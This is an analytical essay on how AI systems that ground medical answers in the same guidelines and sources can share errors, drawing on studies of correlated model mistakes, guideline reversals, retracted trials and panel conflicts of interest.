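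AI systems can cite many of the same sources and still give different answers. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They asked each system 200 questions that call for a list, repeating each question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. They scored the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1, with more weight on the items at the top. Two runs on the same system scored 0.69 on average, and switching to another system lowered the score by 0.18. Runs that cited more of the same domains gave only slightly more similar answers.

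Those results suggest that shared sources don't guarantee shared answers. But Busch-Geertsema and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, and many of their questions had several good answers. Asked for folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini always put the buffalo race Kambala first, while Perplexity never listed it and named three others. Systems have less room to differ in this way when asked for the right drug for a condition. The gap between systems on questions with the most stable answers was less than half the gap on those with the least stable answers.

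The premise that AI systems ground their answers in a handful of trusted syntheses is too strong for systems that search the open web. These systems cite thousands of sites, and mostly different pages from one another. The premise is more plausible for medical products, where there are few guidelines and editors seek them out, but the evidence for this is indirect.

### Mistakes that models share without shared documents

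Systems that read different pages can still make the same mistakes, because the language models that write the answers learned from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Agreement exceeded chance for nearly every pair of models on the first leaderboard and for every pair on the second.

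A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A customer who bought both for variety would have gained almost nothing, and could not have known this from the companies' descriptions.

Agreement also rose with accuracy. On the first leaderboard, Kim and colleagues' regression gives about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the second leaderboard, the same improvement in accuracy raises agreement only from about 40% to 45%, while a shared company adds nearly 7 points. The size of the accuracy effect therefore depends on the models and questions.

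The chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. But test writers often include one wrong answer that looks right, which unrelated test-takers might both choose. Answer keys also contain mistakes, so accurate models will sometimes agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), a study of rough numerical estimates, lists question design and errors in the key as possible causes of correlated errors, alongside training on similar text. The 60% therefore reliably measures how often models agree when marked wrong, but not how much their shared training contributes.

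Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Each model assigns a probability to every answer option. Observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that are right as often as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

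Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options, and are always certain of their answers. If they were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3% (0.2 × 0.2 / 3), so their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

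Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy on both test sets. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. But CAPA makes the same assumption about wrong options as Kim and colleagues' baseline. Both teams also relied mainly on multiple-choice tests, whereas doctors ask open questions.

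Studies from 2026 extend the finding to newer models and other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 open-ended mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. This suggests that every model fails some problems for a common reason. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key would change it noticeably.

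Forecasts appear to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions and found a correlation several times higher than the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites as typical among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable for both people and models, since a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction.

Using models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better, and found that the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation fell to 0.07 for pairs of a leading model and an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. But the open-weight models were less accurate, and mixing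 the two kinds did not always improve a majority vote.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) shows that lowering the correlation between models' errors may do little to reduce the errors they share. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. That share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so the accuracy of a second model used as a check usually matters more than who made it.

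| Study | Task | Average correlation between two models' errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging whether claims are true, from written answers | 0.25 |
| Kohli | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Choosing the better of two answers (leading models from different companies) | 0.42 |
| Chen | Mixed test questions (15 models) | 0.46 |
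| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Rough numerical estimates | 0.59 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 |

The last two rows cover the size and direction of numerical errors, while the others cover only whether an answer was right, so the two groups are not directly comparable. For right-or-wrong questions, 0.25 to 0.46 is a reasonable range for models that share no retrieved documents. None of these studies tested treatment recommendations.

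### How much correlation grounding could add

Existing correlation between systems reduces how much a shared source can add. The table compares two systems from the earlier worked example (s = 5%, t = 90%, e = 2%), each wrong 6.4% of the time, with two equally accurate systems that have no common source. For the pair with a common source, the existing correlation is assumed to persist both on questions the source gets right and on those it gets wrong.

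| Correlation without a shared source | Both wrong, no shared source | Both wrong, shared source | Added by the shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 4.1% | 3.7 points |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.7% | 2.8 points |
| 0.40 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 2.2 points |
| 0.60 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 1.5 points |

If the failures of ungrounded systems already have a correlation of 0.40, the shared source makes joint failure less than twice as common. That is still a substantial increase, and the correlation would rise to about 0.77. Assuming that ungrounded systems fail independently would make joint failure appear ten times as common with the shared source.

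Grounding may add less shared error than this, because popular syntheses and the many pages that restate them are already in models' training text. Two ungrounded models may therefore both repeat a guideline's mistake. The tests above would probably not detect this, because exam writers take their answers from accepted medical knowledge, so a model that repeats a mistaken guideline is marked correct. Measured correlations may therefore leave out the errors that grounding is supposed to spread.

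The table also holds accuracy constant, but developers ground their systems to make them more accurate. If two ungrounded systems' errors already had a correlation of 0.40, and each system was wrong on more than about 11% of questions, they would fail together more often than the grounded pair. Grounding would then raise the correlation but reduce joint failures.

All of these results depend on how often the shared source is wrong. If it were wrong on 1% of questions instead of 5%, with the existing correlation still at 0.40, it would add about 0.5 percentage points to the rate of joint failure instead of 2.2.

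## How often trusted recommendations are reversed

A synthesis can be wrong in three ways. It may go beyond the evidence, for instance by recommending a treatment for patients whom hardly any trials included. It may reflect the available evidence fairly but be contradicted later by a larger or better trial. Or it may rely on invented or badly mishandled data.

Each kind of error needs a different check. An AI system could notice a panel going beyond its evidence by reading the original trials as well as the guideline, and could notice outdated advice by looking for newer trials. Neither check would expose false data, because an invented trial looks like a real one until someone investigates it.

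Researchers can't count errors without knowing the right answers, so they count reversals. A reversal is the finding that an established practice is no better than what it replaced, or the withdrawal of a recommendation for that reason. The count misses mistaken practices that nobody has tested, and some reversals are themselves mistaken.

### Strong recommendations in cardiology

In a study published in *JAMA* in May 2014, Mark Neuman and colleagues took all 619 Class I recommendations from 11 guidelines that the two main American cardiology societies issued between 1998 and 2007, and looked for each one in the next version of its guideline. According to a summary by the American College of Cardiology (2014), the societies kept 495 (80.0%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9.2%) and omitted 67 (10.8%).

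Neuman's team counted a recommendation as downgraded or reversed if the new version was less definite or said the opposite. An AI system that repeated the old advice would be slightly overconfident if the new version was less definite, and wrong if it said the opposite. Omissions are harder to interpret, because a panel may drop a recommendation that was mistaken, that has become routine practice, or that another guideline now covers.

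The evidence behind a recommendation predicted whether it would last. The odds ratios below compare the odds that a recommendation was downgraded, reversed or omitted with the odds for recommendations supported by several randomised trials. They adjust for differences between guidelines.

| Evidence behind the recommendation | Kept at the next revision | Odds ratio for losing it (95% confidence interval) |
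|---|---|---|
| Several randomised trials | 90.5% | 1 (comparison group) |
| One randomised trial, or observational studies | 81.0% | 3.49 (1.45 to 8.41) |
| Expert opinion | 73.7% | 3.14 (1.69 to 5.85) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank recommendations based on opinion against those based on a single trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Study Assesses Strength of Clinical Practice Guidelines Over Time* (2014) reports that the level of evidence was available for only 448 recommendations, so these figures leave out the other 171.

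Even among recommendations backed by several trials, the societies downgraded or reversed 3.8% and omitted 5.7%, according to NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014). Those percentages correspond to about 4 and 6 recommendations out of 105, so the true rate of downgrades and reversals could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

The share of recommendations kept also varies widely by topic, which an average doesn't show. One guideline kept 94.1% of its Class I recommendations and another kept only 15.4%, though the second figure must come from a short list, since its confidence interval runs from 1.9% to 45.4%.

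Most cardiology recommendations still lack Level A evidence, the level at which recommendations most often survive revision. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* covers 76 European and American guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of all their recommendations, 48.9% were Class I, but only 14.1% had Level A evidence, and 46.0% had Level C. The Level A share stayed about the same over the 12 years. If recommendations at each level survived as often as those Neuman studied, the next revisions would weaken or drop about 21% of them. This projection is rough because Neuman studied only Class I recommendations.

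### Trials of practices already in use

Another approach starts from trials and counts how often they contradict what doctors already do. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. The researchers found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice. In 415 of them, an established practice appeared to be no better than an older or simpler one. The researchers removed 19 that a systematic review contradicted, which left 396 reversals.

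They report this as 13% of all the trials, but 1,373 of those trials tested new practices, which had no established use to reverse. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the reversal rate was 24%.

That figure depends on how much confirmation one requires. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the rate to about 13%. Some of the unconfirmed reversals may involve practices with benefits that the trial was too small to show. In one listed trial, of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, the risk of dying of breast cancer was 17% lower with screening. The confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 4% higher, so a substantial benefit was possible but not established.

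Some reversed practices did not come from a guideline, such as using activity trackers to help people lose weight. In other cases, AI systems relying on official advice would have been wrong together. The American and British colleges of obstetricians both supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters break early, at 34 weeks or later, mainly to protect the baby from infection. In a trial with more than 1,800 women, immediate delivery did not significantly reduce serious infections, and more of the babies had trouble breathing.

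*The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to three leading cancer journals from 2009 to 2018 and found 64 reversals among 1,542 randomised trials, or 4%. Only 495 of the trials tested established practices, so the comparable rate is 13%. For 41 of the 64 reversals, no meta-analysis existed to confirm or refute the result. Haslam and colleagues also caution that some of the practices were never widespread, and that the study could not record how strongly anyone had recommended each practice.

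The 24% and 13% are best read as rates for contested practices. Researchers have more reason to test a treatment they doubt, and an ethics committee is unlikely to let them withhold one that everyone is sure works. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. All of this would make reversals more common among tested practices than among practices in general. On the other hand, many untested practices rest on opinion, and in Neuman's study such advice was less durable than advice supported by several trials.

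### Reversals in gastroenterology guidelines

The lowest reversal rate comes from digestive medicine. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) searched the guidelines that 20 societies published between 1990 and 2019. It compared successive versions on 129 topics and found 11 reversals, in 10 guidelines.

About 8% of the guidelines therefore contained a reversal, but each guideline makes many recommendations. If the average were 20, the rate per recommendation would be only 0.4%. Gholami and colleagues also counted a reversal only if the newer version recommended against the earlier advice without putting a new test or treatment in its place. Replacing a poor drug with a better one would not count, although an AI system that still recommended the old drug would be wrong.

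Two of the 11 reversals concern the same drug. In 2010 an American guideline suggested considering pentoxifylline for severe alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, because one trial had found fewer deaths. In 2012 a European guideline recommended it for some of these patients, citing that trial and two others. By 2018 more trials had found no improvement in short-term survival, and both societies withdrew their support. A doctor who compared an AI system grounded in the American guideline with one grounded in the European guideline would have received broadly the same wrong advice from both.

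In another case, the error passed from one guideline to another. The American endoscopy society's 2003 guideline advised giving high-risk patients antibiotics before some procedures to prevent heart infections. It cited only a guideline from the American Heart Association as evidence. The society reversed the advice in 2008, again citing only a Heart Association guideline.

### Why the rates differ

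The studies divide by different things, which explains much of the spread.

| Study | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuman and colleagues | Class I recommendations downgraded or reversed | 619 recommendations | 9.2% |
| Neuman and colleagues | Class I recommendations downgraded, reversed or omitted | 619 recommendations | 20.0% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | Established practices that a trial found no better | 1,644 trials | 24% |
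| Haslam and colleagues | The same, in cancer care | 495 trials | 13% |
| Gholami and colleagues | Guidelines with at least one reversal | 129 guidelines | 8% |

None of these counts includes missing advice, such as the recommendation on SGLT2 inhibitors that the European cardiology society did not add until 2023.

Panels can also keep advice after larger trials fail to support it. *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials* looked at treatments for critically ill patients that had improved survival in a trial at a single hospital. Guidelines recommended or suggested seven of these treatments based on those trials. Multicentre trials later found no effect on mortality. The guidelines no longer support two of the seven but still suggest the other five. A panel may have good reasons to keep suggesting a treatment, such as a benefit other than survival,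 but if it is mistaken, a count of reversals will not include that mistake.

### Compression stockings after stroke

Patients who cannot walk after a stroke often develop blood clots in the deep leg veins. Blood-thinning drugs help prevent these clots, but they cause enough bleeding to cancel most of the benefit. In early 2009, most national stroke guidelines recommended tight elastic stockings to prevent the clots. NICE had just drafted similar advice, with thigh-length stockings as one of three mechanical methods.

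The guideline panels had extrapolated from surgical patients to stroke patients. A systematic review of 17 randomised trials had found that stockings cut the odds of a clot by 63%, but 15 of those trials enrolled surgical patients and only one enrolled stroke patients. In that trial, 7 of 65 patients with stockings developed clots, compared with 7 of 32 without, a difference that could easily have been chance.

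Dennis, Cranswick and colleagues (2009) reported the first large test, CLOTS 1, in *Effectiveness of thigh-length graduated compression stockings*. They randomly assigned 2,518 immobile stroke patients at 64 hospitals in the UK, Italy and Australia to usual care with or without thigh-length stockings. Technicians scanned the larger leg veins without knowing which patients had worn stockings, and found clots in 10.0% of the patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without. The confidence interval excluded any benefit larger than about 3 percentage points, which is less than the 4 points the trial's steering committee had judged to be the smallest worthwhile benefit.

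The stockings also did harm. Blisters, ulcers and other skin damage affected 5% of patients who wore them and 1% of those who did not, or about 38 extra cases per 1,000 patients. The staff who recorded the damage knew who wore stockings, so the true difference may be smaller. Dennis and colleagues suggest that surgical patients seemed to benefit because they can put stockings on before the operation and need them only briefly, whereas stroke patients are already paralysed when treatment starts and may stay immobile for weeks.

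If a doctor had asked several AI systems about such a patient in early 2009, every system grounded in a guideline that recommended stockings would have recommended them. The answers would have scored well for faithfulness, and the citations would have led to real guidelines. A more cautious system that opened the systematic review could have warned that nearly all the trials were in surgical patients. But it could not have reported that stockings don't work after a stroke, because researchers had not yet found this out.

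The trial appeared in June 2009. NICE withdrew its draft advice in February 2010 and told doctors not to offer the stockings to stroke patients. Scotland's guideline body, SIGN, advised against them in June 2010, according to STARs' *The results of the CLOTS trial changed National Guidelines*, a training page for stroke staff. For up to a year, a system restricted to guidelines would have kept recommending a treatment that a large trial had found useless. Once developers loaded the new guidelines, all the systems would have changed their answer, unless their language models relied on older advice from training.

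*Patients with venous thromboembolism after spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports that other recent guidelines recommend stockings, inflatable leg sleeves or both to prevent clots. CLOTS 3, a later trial by the same group, found that the sleeves help. Systems grounded in different guidelines could therefore have disagreed after 2010, which would have given a doctor reason to look up the trials.

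Doubts about compression stockings have since extended to surgical patients, the group studied in the original evidence. *Graduated compression stockings as adjuvant to pharmaco-thromboprophylaxis in elective surgical patients*, a 2020 trial, did not support adding stockings when patients already receive clot-preventing drugs. In its *2023 exceptional surveillance of venous thromboembolism in over 16s*, NICE considered the trial and left the guideline unchanged. If NICE is wrong, every system that relies on its guideline is wrong too, but no count of reversals will include the error unless NICE changes the recommendation.

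### How quickly guidelines go out of date

The evidence behind a guideline is already old when the guideline is published. For German guidelines with a patient version, the median gap between the literature search and publication was 25 months, and the longest was 56, according to *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines*. The patient versions came out a median of 36 months after the search. An AI system that retrieved a patient version could therefore give three-year-old evidence from a recently dated document.

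The guideline then ages until someone revises it. *Updated recommendations* compared nine updated NICE guidelines with their predecessors and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. If a guideline with the German delay were replaced after 7.2 years, its literature search would be more than nine years old by then.

Much of the advice in clinical guidelines is still sound after several years. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* checked 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines against the four to five years of research that followed. It identified 25 (22%) that potentially needed an update, which can mean anything from a new dose to a reversal. Panels don't run these checks more often because they take so much work. The researchers retrieved 39,136 references, and only 69 of them mattered.

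During the COVID-19 pandemic, NICE tried having staff continuously monitor new research and update individual recommendations as needed. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) followed 1,182 of these recommendations in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*. Half had gone out of date within 739 days, and those about treatments lasted a median of 354 days. An earlier analysis found that ordinary NICE guidelines lasted a median of 60 months. COVID-19 was a new disease with an unusual number of trials, so most other advice should last longer. Still, a system that refreshed its library once a year would have given many obsolete answers about COVID-19 treatments.

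It can take even longer for anyone to discover that a practice doesn't work. In Haslam and colleagues' cancer study, the reversed practices had been in use for a median of at least 9 years, and one for 50. According to the American College of Cardiology, the guideline researcher Paul Shekelle wrote in an editorial on Neuman's study that guideline bodies would need more resources for monitoring and a change of mindset. Editors of reference works can act on a new trial before the guideline changes, but they still have to wait for someone to run the trial.

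### Reviews and guidelines that rest on false data

Journals retract a trial when they find its results are unreliable, but the reviews that used it usually stay unchanged. In the VITALITY project, Xu, Fan and colleagues (*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, 2025) identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. They then recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials.

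Among the meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, the estimated effect changed direction in 8.4%, for example from favouring a treatment to favouring the alternative. Statistical significance appeared or disappeared in 16.0%, and both direction and significance changed in 3.9%. Meta-analyses with few trials were the most vulnerable. These percentages do not give a general error rate, because they exclude meta-analyses without a retracted trial. A change of direction can also be trivial if the original estimate was close to zero.

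In 68 of the reviews, at least one result changed so much that the conclusion no longer held. Nineteen of the 68 were Cochrane reviews, which have a reputation for rigour. Xu and colleagues found 157 guidelines and similar documents that used evidence from the 68 reviews, including some published by the World Health Organization and the National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

Using a contaminated review does not necessarily make a recommendation wrong. Na He, Suodi Zhai and Zhiling Zhang (2025), in *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials*, point out that panels also weigh the certainty of evidence, other outcomes and patients' values. One of Xu and colleagues' examples supports this point. A review of drugs for nausea after surgery compared droperidol with granisetron in 19 trials, but only three remained after retractions. The comparison then no longer favoured granisetron,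 but the guideline that cited the review had not used that result.

The damage may have been greater in another example, a 2019 Canadian infertility guideline that advised against using aromatase inhibitors alone because they offered no advantage over an older drug, clomiphene. The guideline graded this advice Level 1A and drew on a review that had pooled four trials of how many egg-bearing follicles matured. One of the four was later retracted, and without it the estimate switched from slightly favouring clomiphene to slightly favouring the aromatase inhibitor. The number of follicles is only an indirect guide to pregnancy, so the advice may still be right. But the grade did not account for the risk of false data, because panels assume the data are real when they grade trials.

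In 38% of the 847 reviews, at least one trial had already been retracted when the review came out, so the reviewers could have excluded it. The other reviewers could only have corrected their work afterwards, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the share of reviews corrected after a retraction at 5%. CRESS, a French research centre, describes a 2025 study that found 50 reviews in the 25 top general medical journals that included retracted studies. Most of these reviews had appeared before the retraction. Retractions also miss some false data, because they can take years and, as *Beyond retractions* argues, many flawed studies are never retracted.

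European guidelines from 2009 recommended starting beta-blockers, drugs that slow the heart, before surgery in patients at risk of heart problems. The recommendation was Class I or IIa, depending on the patient. The main evidence that this saved lives came from DECREASE, a group of Dutch trials. Investigators from the hospital that ran the trials later found serious flaws in every one they were able to examine, and concluded that one trial's data were fictitious. The European society that issued the guidelines left them in place, according to the NHS's *Meta analysis of secure randomised controlled trials*.

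The meta-analysis that this NHS page summarises left out DECREASE and pooled the nine remaining trials. Of 5,264 patients who received beta-blockers, 162 died, compared with 129 of 5,265 who received a placebo. The pooled risk of death was 27% higher with beta-blockers (95% confidence interval 1% to 60%), or about six extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The drugs prevented some non-fatal heart attacks but increased strokes. One large trial, POISE, dominated the result, and critics have argued that its dose was too high and that treatment started too close to surgery. The American societies commissioned a new review, *Perioperative beta blockade in noncardiac surgery* (2014), before revising their own guideline.

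A system grounded in the 2009 guideline would have advised doctors to start a drug that probably increased deaths. A system that read the trials itself could have made the same mistake. It would have found both DECREASE and POISE, which was published in 2008, but it could not have told from the papers which data were sound.

### What source error rate to assume

Neuman's figures count recommendations that changed between two versions, so the source error rate s, the share of recommendations that are wrong when someone asks, has to be estimated from them. If the 9.2% that the societies downgraded or reversed had been wrong since publication, s would be 9.2% throughout. If they became wrong at a steady rate between versions, s would average half that, 4.6%. For recommendations supported by several trials, the same reasoning gives 1.9% to 3.8%.

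These estimates could be too high because some downgrades are minor, or too low because they don't count omitted recommendations, missing advice or undiscovered errors. A reasonable range is 5% to 10% for all strong recommendations and about 2% to 4% for those that rest on several trials. For practices that researchers doubt enough to test, the trial studies suggest 13% to 24%.

The next table shows the results of the shared-source model for values from these ranges, with the pass-on rate still at 90% and other errors at 2%.

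| Type of advice | Source wrong (s) | Each system wrong | Two systems both wrong | Both wrong if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by several trials | 2% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Strong recommendations, low estimate | 5% | 6.4% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Strong recommendations, high estimate | 10% | 10.8% | 8.1% | 1.2% |
| Contested practices | 24% | 23.1% | 19.5% | 5.3% |

Which row applies depends on what people ask. Doctors tend to look things up when they are unsure. If they are unsure because the evidence is weak, s would be higher than the average for recommendations. But they also ask about doses and other settled facts, which would lower s. No study has tracked whether the advice clinicians received from AI systems in answer to their questions was later reversed.

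Since the level of evidence predicts which advice will last, a system could warn users whenever a recommendation is not supported by several trials. In cardiology, that warning would appear on about 86% of recommendations. Most of those recommendations would survive the next revision, and doctors would probably soon stop reading the warnings.

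## Conflicts of interest and control over the source

A doctor who doubts one guideline can look up another. The second will usually be right where the first is wrong if the two panels err for unrelated reasons, but it won't help if both are biased in the same direction. Conflicts of interest can cause such a shared bias, because experts on different panels often work for the same drug companies or belong to the same specialty. Bias almost always overstates benefits and understates harms, according to Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2011), in *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development*.

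Suppose a drug does slightly more harm than good, with a true net benefit of −1 on some scale. Each panel's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A reader averages the estimates of several panels and favours the drug if the average is above zero. The table gives the chance that the reader mistakenly favours the drug when the panels are unbiased and when they all overestimate the benefit by 2 on average.

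| Panels averaged | Drug wrongly favoured, no lean | Drug wrongly favoured, shared lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 13% | 87% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 99.4% |

If panels share a bias b and their independent random errors have variance σ², the average of n panels has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n. Consulting more panels reduces only the second term. This almost eliminates the risk of a wrong conclusion when there is no shared bias, but makes a wrong conclusion almost certain when the bias is large enough to change the answer.

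A small bias does little harm unless the decision is close. If the panels overestimated by 0.5 instead of 2, the average of 25 panels would favour the drug only 11% of the time. A bias in a known direction is also easier to allow for than random error. A reader who knows that panels tend to favour drugs can put more trust in a panel that advises against one.

### How many panel members have conflicts

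Most studies of conflicts depend on what panel members choose to disclose. Denmark allows a better count because doctors there need official permission to take payment from a drug company, and the regulator publishes their names. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) checked the writers of 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment against this list. Of 254 authors, 135 (53%) had worked with a drug company in the previous three years, most often as consultants, advisers or employees. In eight guidelines, every author had done so. Only one guideline disclosed any conflicts.

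In Denmark, 53% of guideline authors had a registered tie to a company, compared with about 8.5% of practising doctors. This is presumably because companies and medical societies both look for the leading experts on a disease. The 53% includes ties to companies whose products the guideline did not cover, though Bindslev and colleagues think such cases are uncommon. They also warn that Denmark's disclosure record may be unusually poor, since American guidelines disclose more.

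Rules against conflicts don't always keep conflicted experts off panels. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Campsall, Colizza and colleagues, 2016) examined 290 guidelines from 2012 and surveyed the 95 organisations behind them. Of the respondents, 41 required a majority of panel members to be free of conflicts, yet 25 of those 41 had issued a guideline in which the majority disclosed financial ties to drug or device companies. Some of the 25 may not have broken their own rule. A few policies could be newer than the guidelines, since the survey took place a year or two later, and an organisation may not count every tie as a conflict.

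At least 60 of the 95 organisations also took industry money, but only four of the 290 guidelines disclosed any such relationship. About half the guidelines had no statement on panel members' ties. An AI system that showed the disclosures with each recommendation would therefore often have had nothing to show. These figures are old, and disclosure has probably improved since, but Lima and colleagues cite a 2019 review in which 32% of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

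### Whether conflicts change recommendations

These counts show how often outside interests could influence a panel. The Cochrane review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) examined whether they do by comparing documents with and without financial conflicts. A relative risk above 1 means that documents with conflicts recommended the drug or device more often.

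| Type of document | Documents | Relative risk of a favourable recommendation (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69) |
| Reports of drug advisory committees | 629 | 1.20 (0.99 to 1.45) |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 (0.91 to 7.55) |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.49) |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 (1.09 to 1.44) |

If panels without conflicts recommended 40 drugs out of 100, a relative risk of 1.26 would mean that conflicted panels recommended about 50. The confidence interval for guidelines runs from 37 to 68. Because that range includes 40, the guideline studies alone do not rule out zero effect, and Lima and colleagues point out that conflicts could make favourable recommendations less likely.

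Combining the four document types narrows the interval enough to exclude zero. But the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance, and only 6% of the documents in it are guidelines. The combined result applies to guidelines only if conflicts affect guideline panels about as much as they affect editorial writers or advisory committee members. A panel that follows a formal grading method might be harder to influence.

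The results may also be confounded. In 15 of the review's 21 studies, the conflicted and unconflicted documents could have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs for different patients. Suppose a company has a highly effective new drug for a disease and hires many specialists in that disease as advisers. Panels on the disease will have many conflicted members and will recommend the drug, but they would have recommended it anyway because it works. In a simple comparison, the conflicts would look like the cause of the recommendation.

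One way to reduce this problem is to compare guidelines on the same disease. *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines for Glycemic Control* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 guidelines on type 2 diabetes. The share of authors with financial ties ranged from none to 94%, but ties to a drug's maker were not significantly related to whether a guideline recommended the drug. American guidelines had about five times the same odds as other guidelines of recommending a given drug, although on average their authors were only slightly more likely to have ties (46% against 42%).

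Thirteen guidelines are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers also counted a drug as recommended if the guideline listed it as suitable for any group of patients, however restricted, so their count would not have shown whether a panel favoured a sponsor's drug by recommending it earlier or for more people.

Campsall and colleagues found indirect evidence that conflicts of interest affect recommendations. For each additional safeguard in an organisation's conflict policy, such as barring conflicted members from voting, its guidelines contained 9% fewer recommendations for patented products and 32% more recommendations against them. However, organisations with many safeguards may differ in other ways, including the diseases they cover.

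Guideline panels with conflicts of interest probably lean modestly towards drugs and devices, but the size of this lean is very uncertain. At a relative risk of 1.26, about one in five of their favourable recommendations would be due to the conflicts. Some of those would probably be right by chance, so the share that is mistaken because of the conflicts would probably be smaller.

The source error rate estimated from reversals already includes some mistakes caused by conflicts of interest, because later panels will have withdrawn them. But a new panel with the same conflicts may keep the mistaken advice, and a count of reversals would then miss it.

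### Antidepressant meta-analyses

Panels rely on meta-analyses, which can also have conflicts of interest. *Meta-analyses with industry involvement are massively published and report no caveats* (2015) covers 185 meta-analyses of antidepressants for depression published between 2007 and early 2014. Of these, 147 (79%) had industry funding or an author with employment or other ties to industry.

The researchers checked whether the conclusion of each abstract included anything negative about the drugs' effectiveness or safety. It did in one of the 54 meta-analyses that had an employee of the drug's manufacturer as an author (2%), compared with 57 of the other 131 (44%). Of those 131, 93 had some weaker link to industry.

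The contrast is much larger than the one for guidelines, but it concerns wording. A missing caveat doesn't make the pooled estimate wrong, and manufacturers may choose questions with favourable answers. The wording still matters for AI systems that retrieve abstracts. Including the 54 employee-authored papers raises the share of abstracts with no caveat from 56% to 69%. A system that judged opinion by counting abstracts would find more enthusiasm for the drugs, partly because their makers had written more papers.

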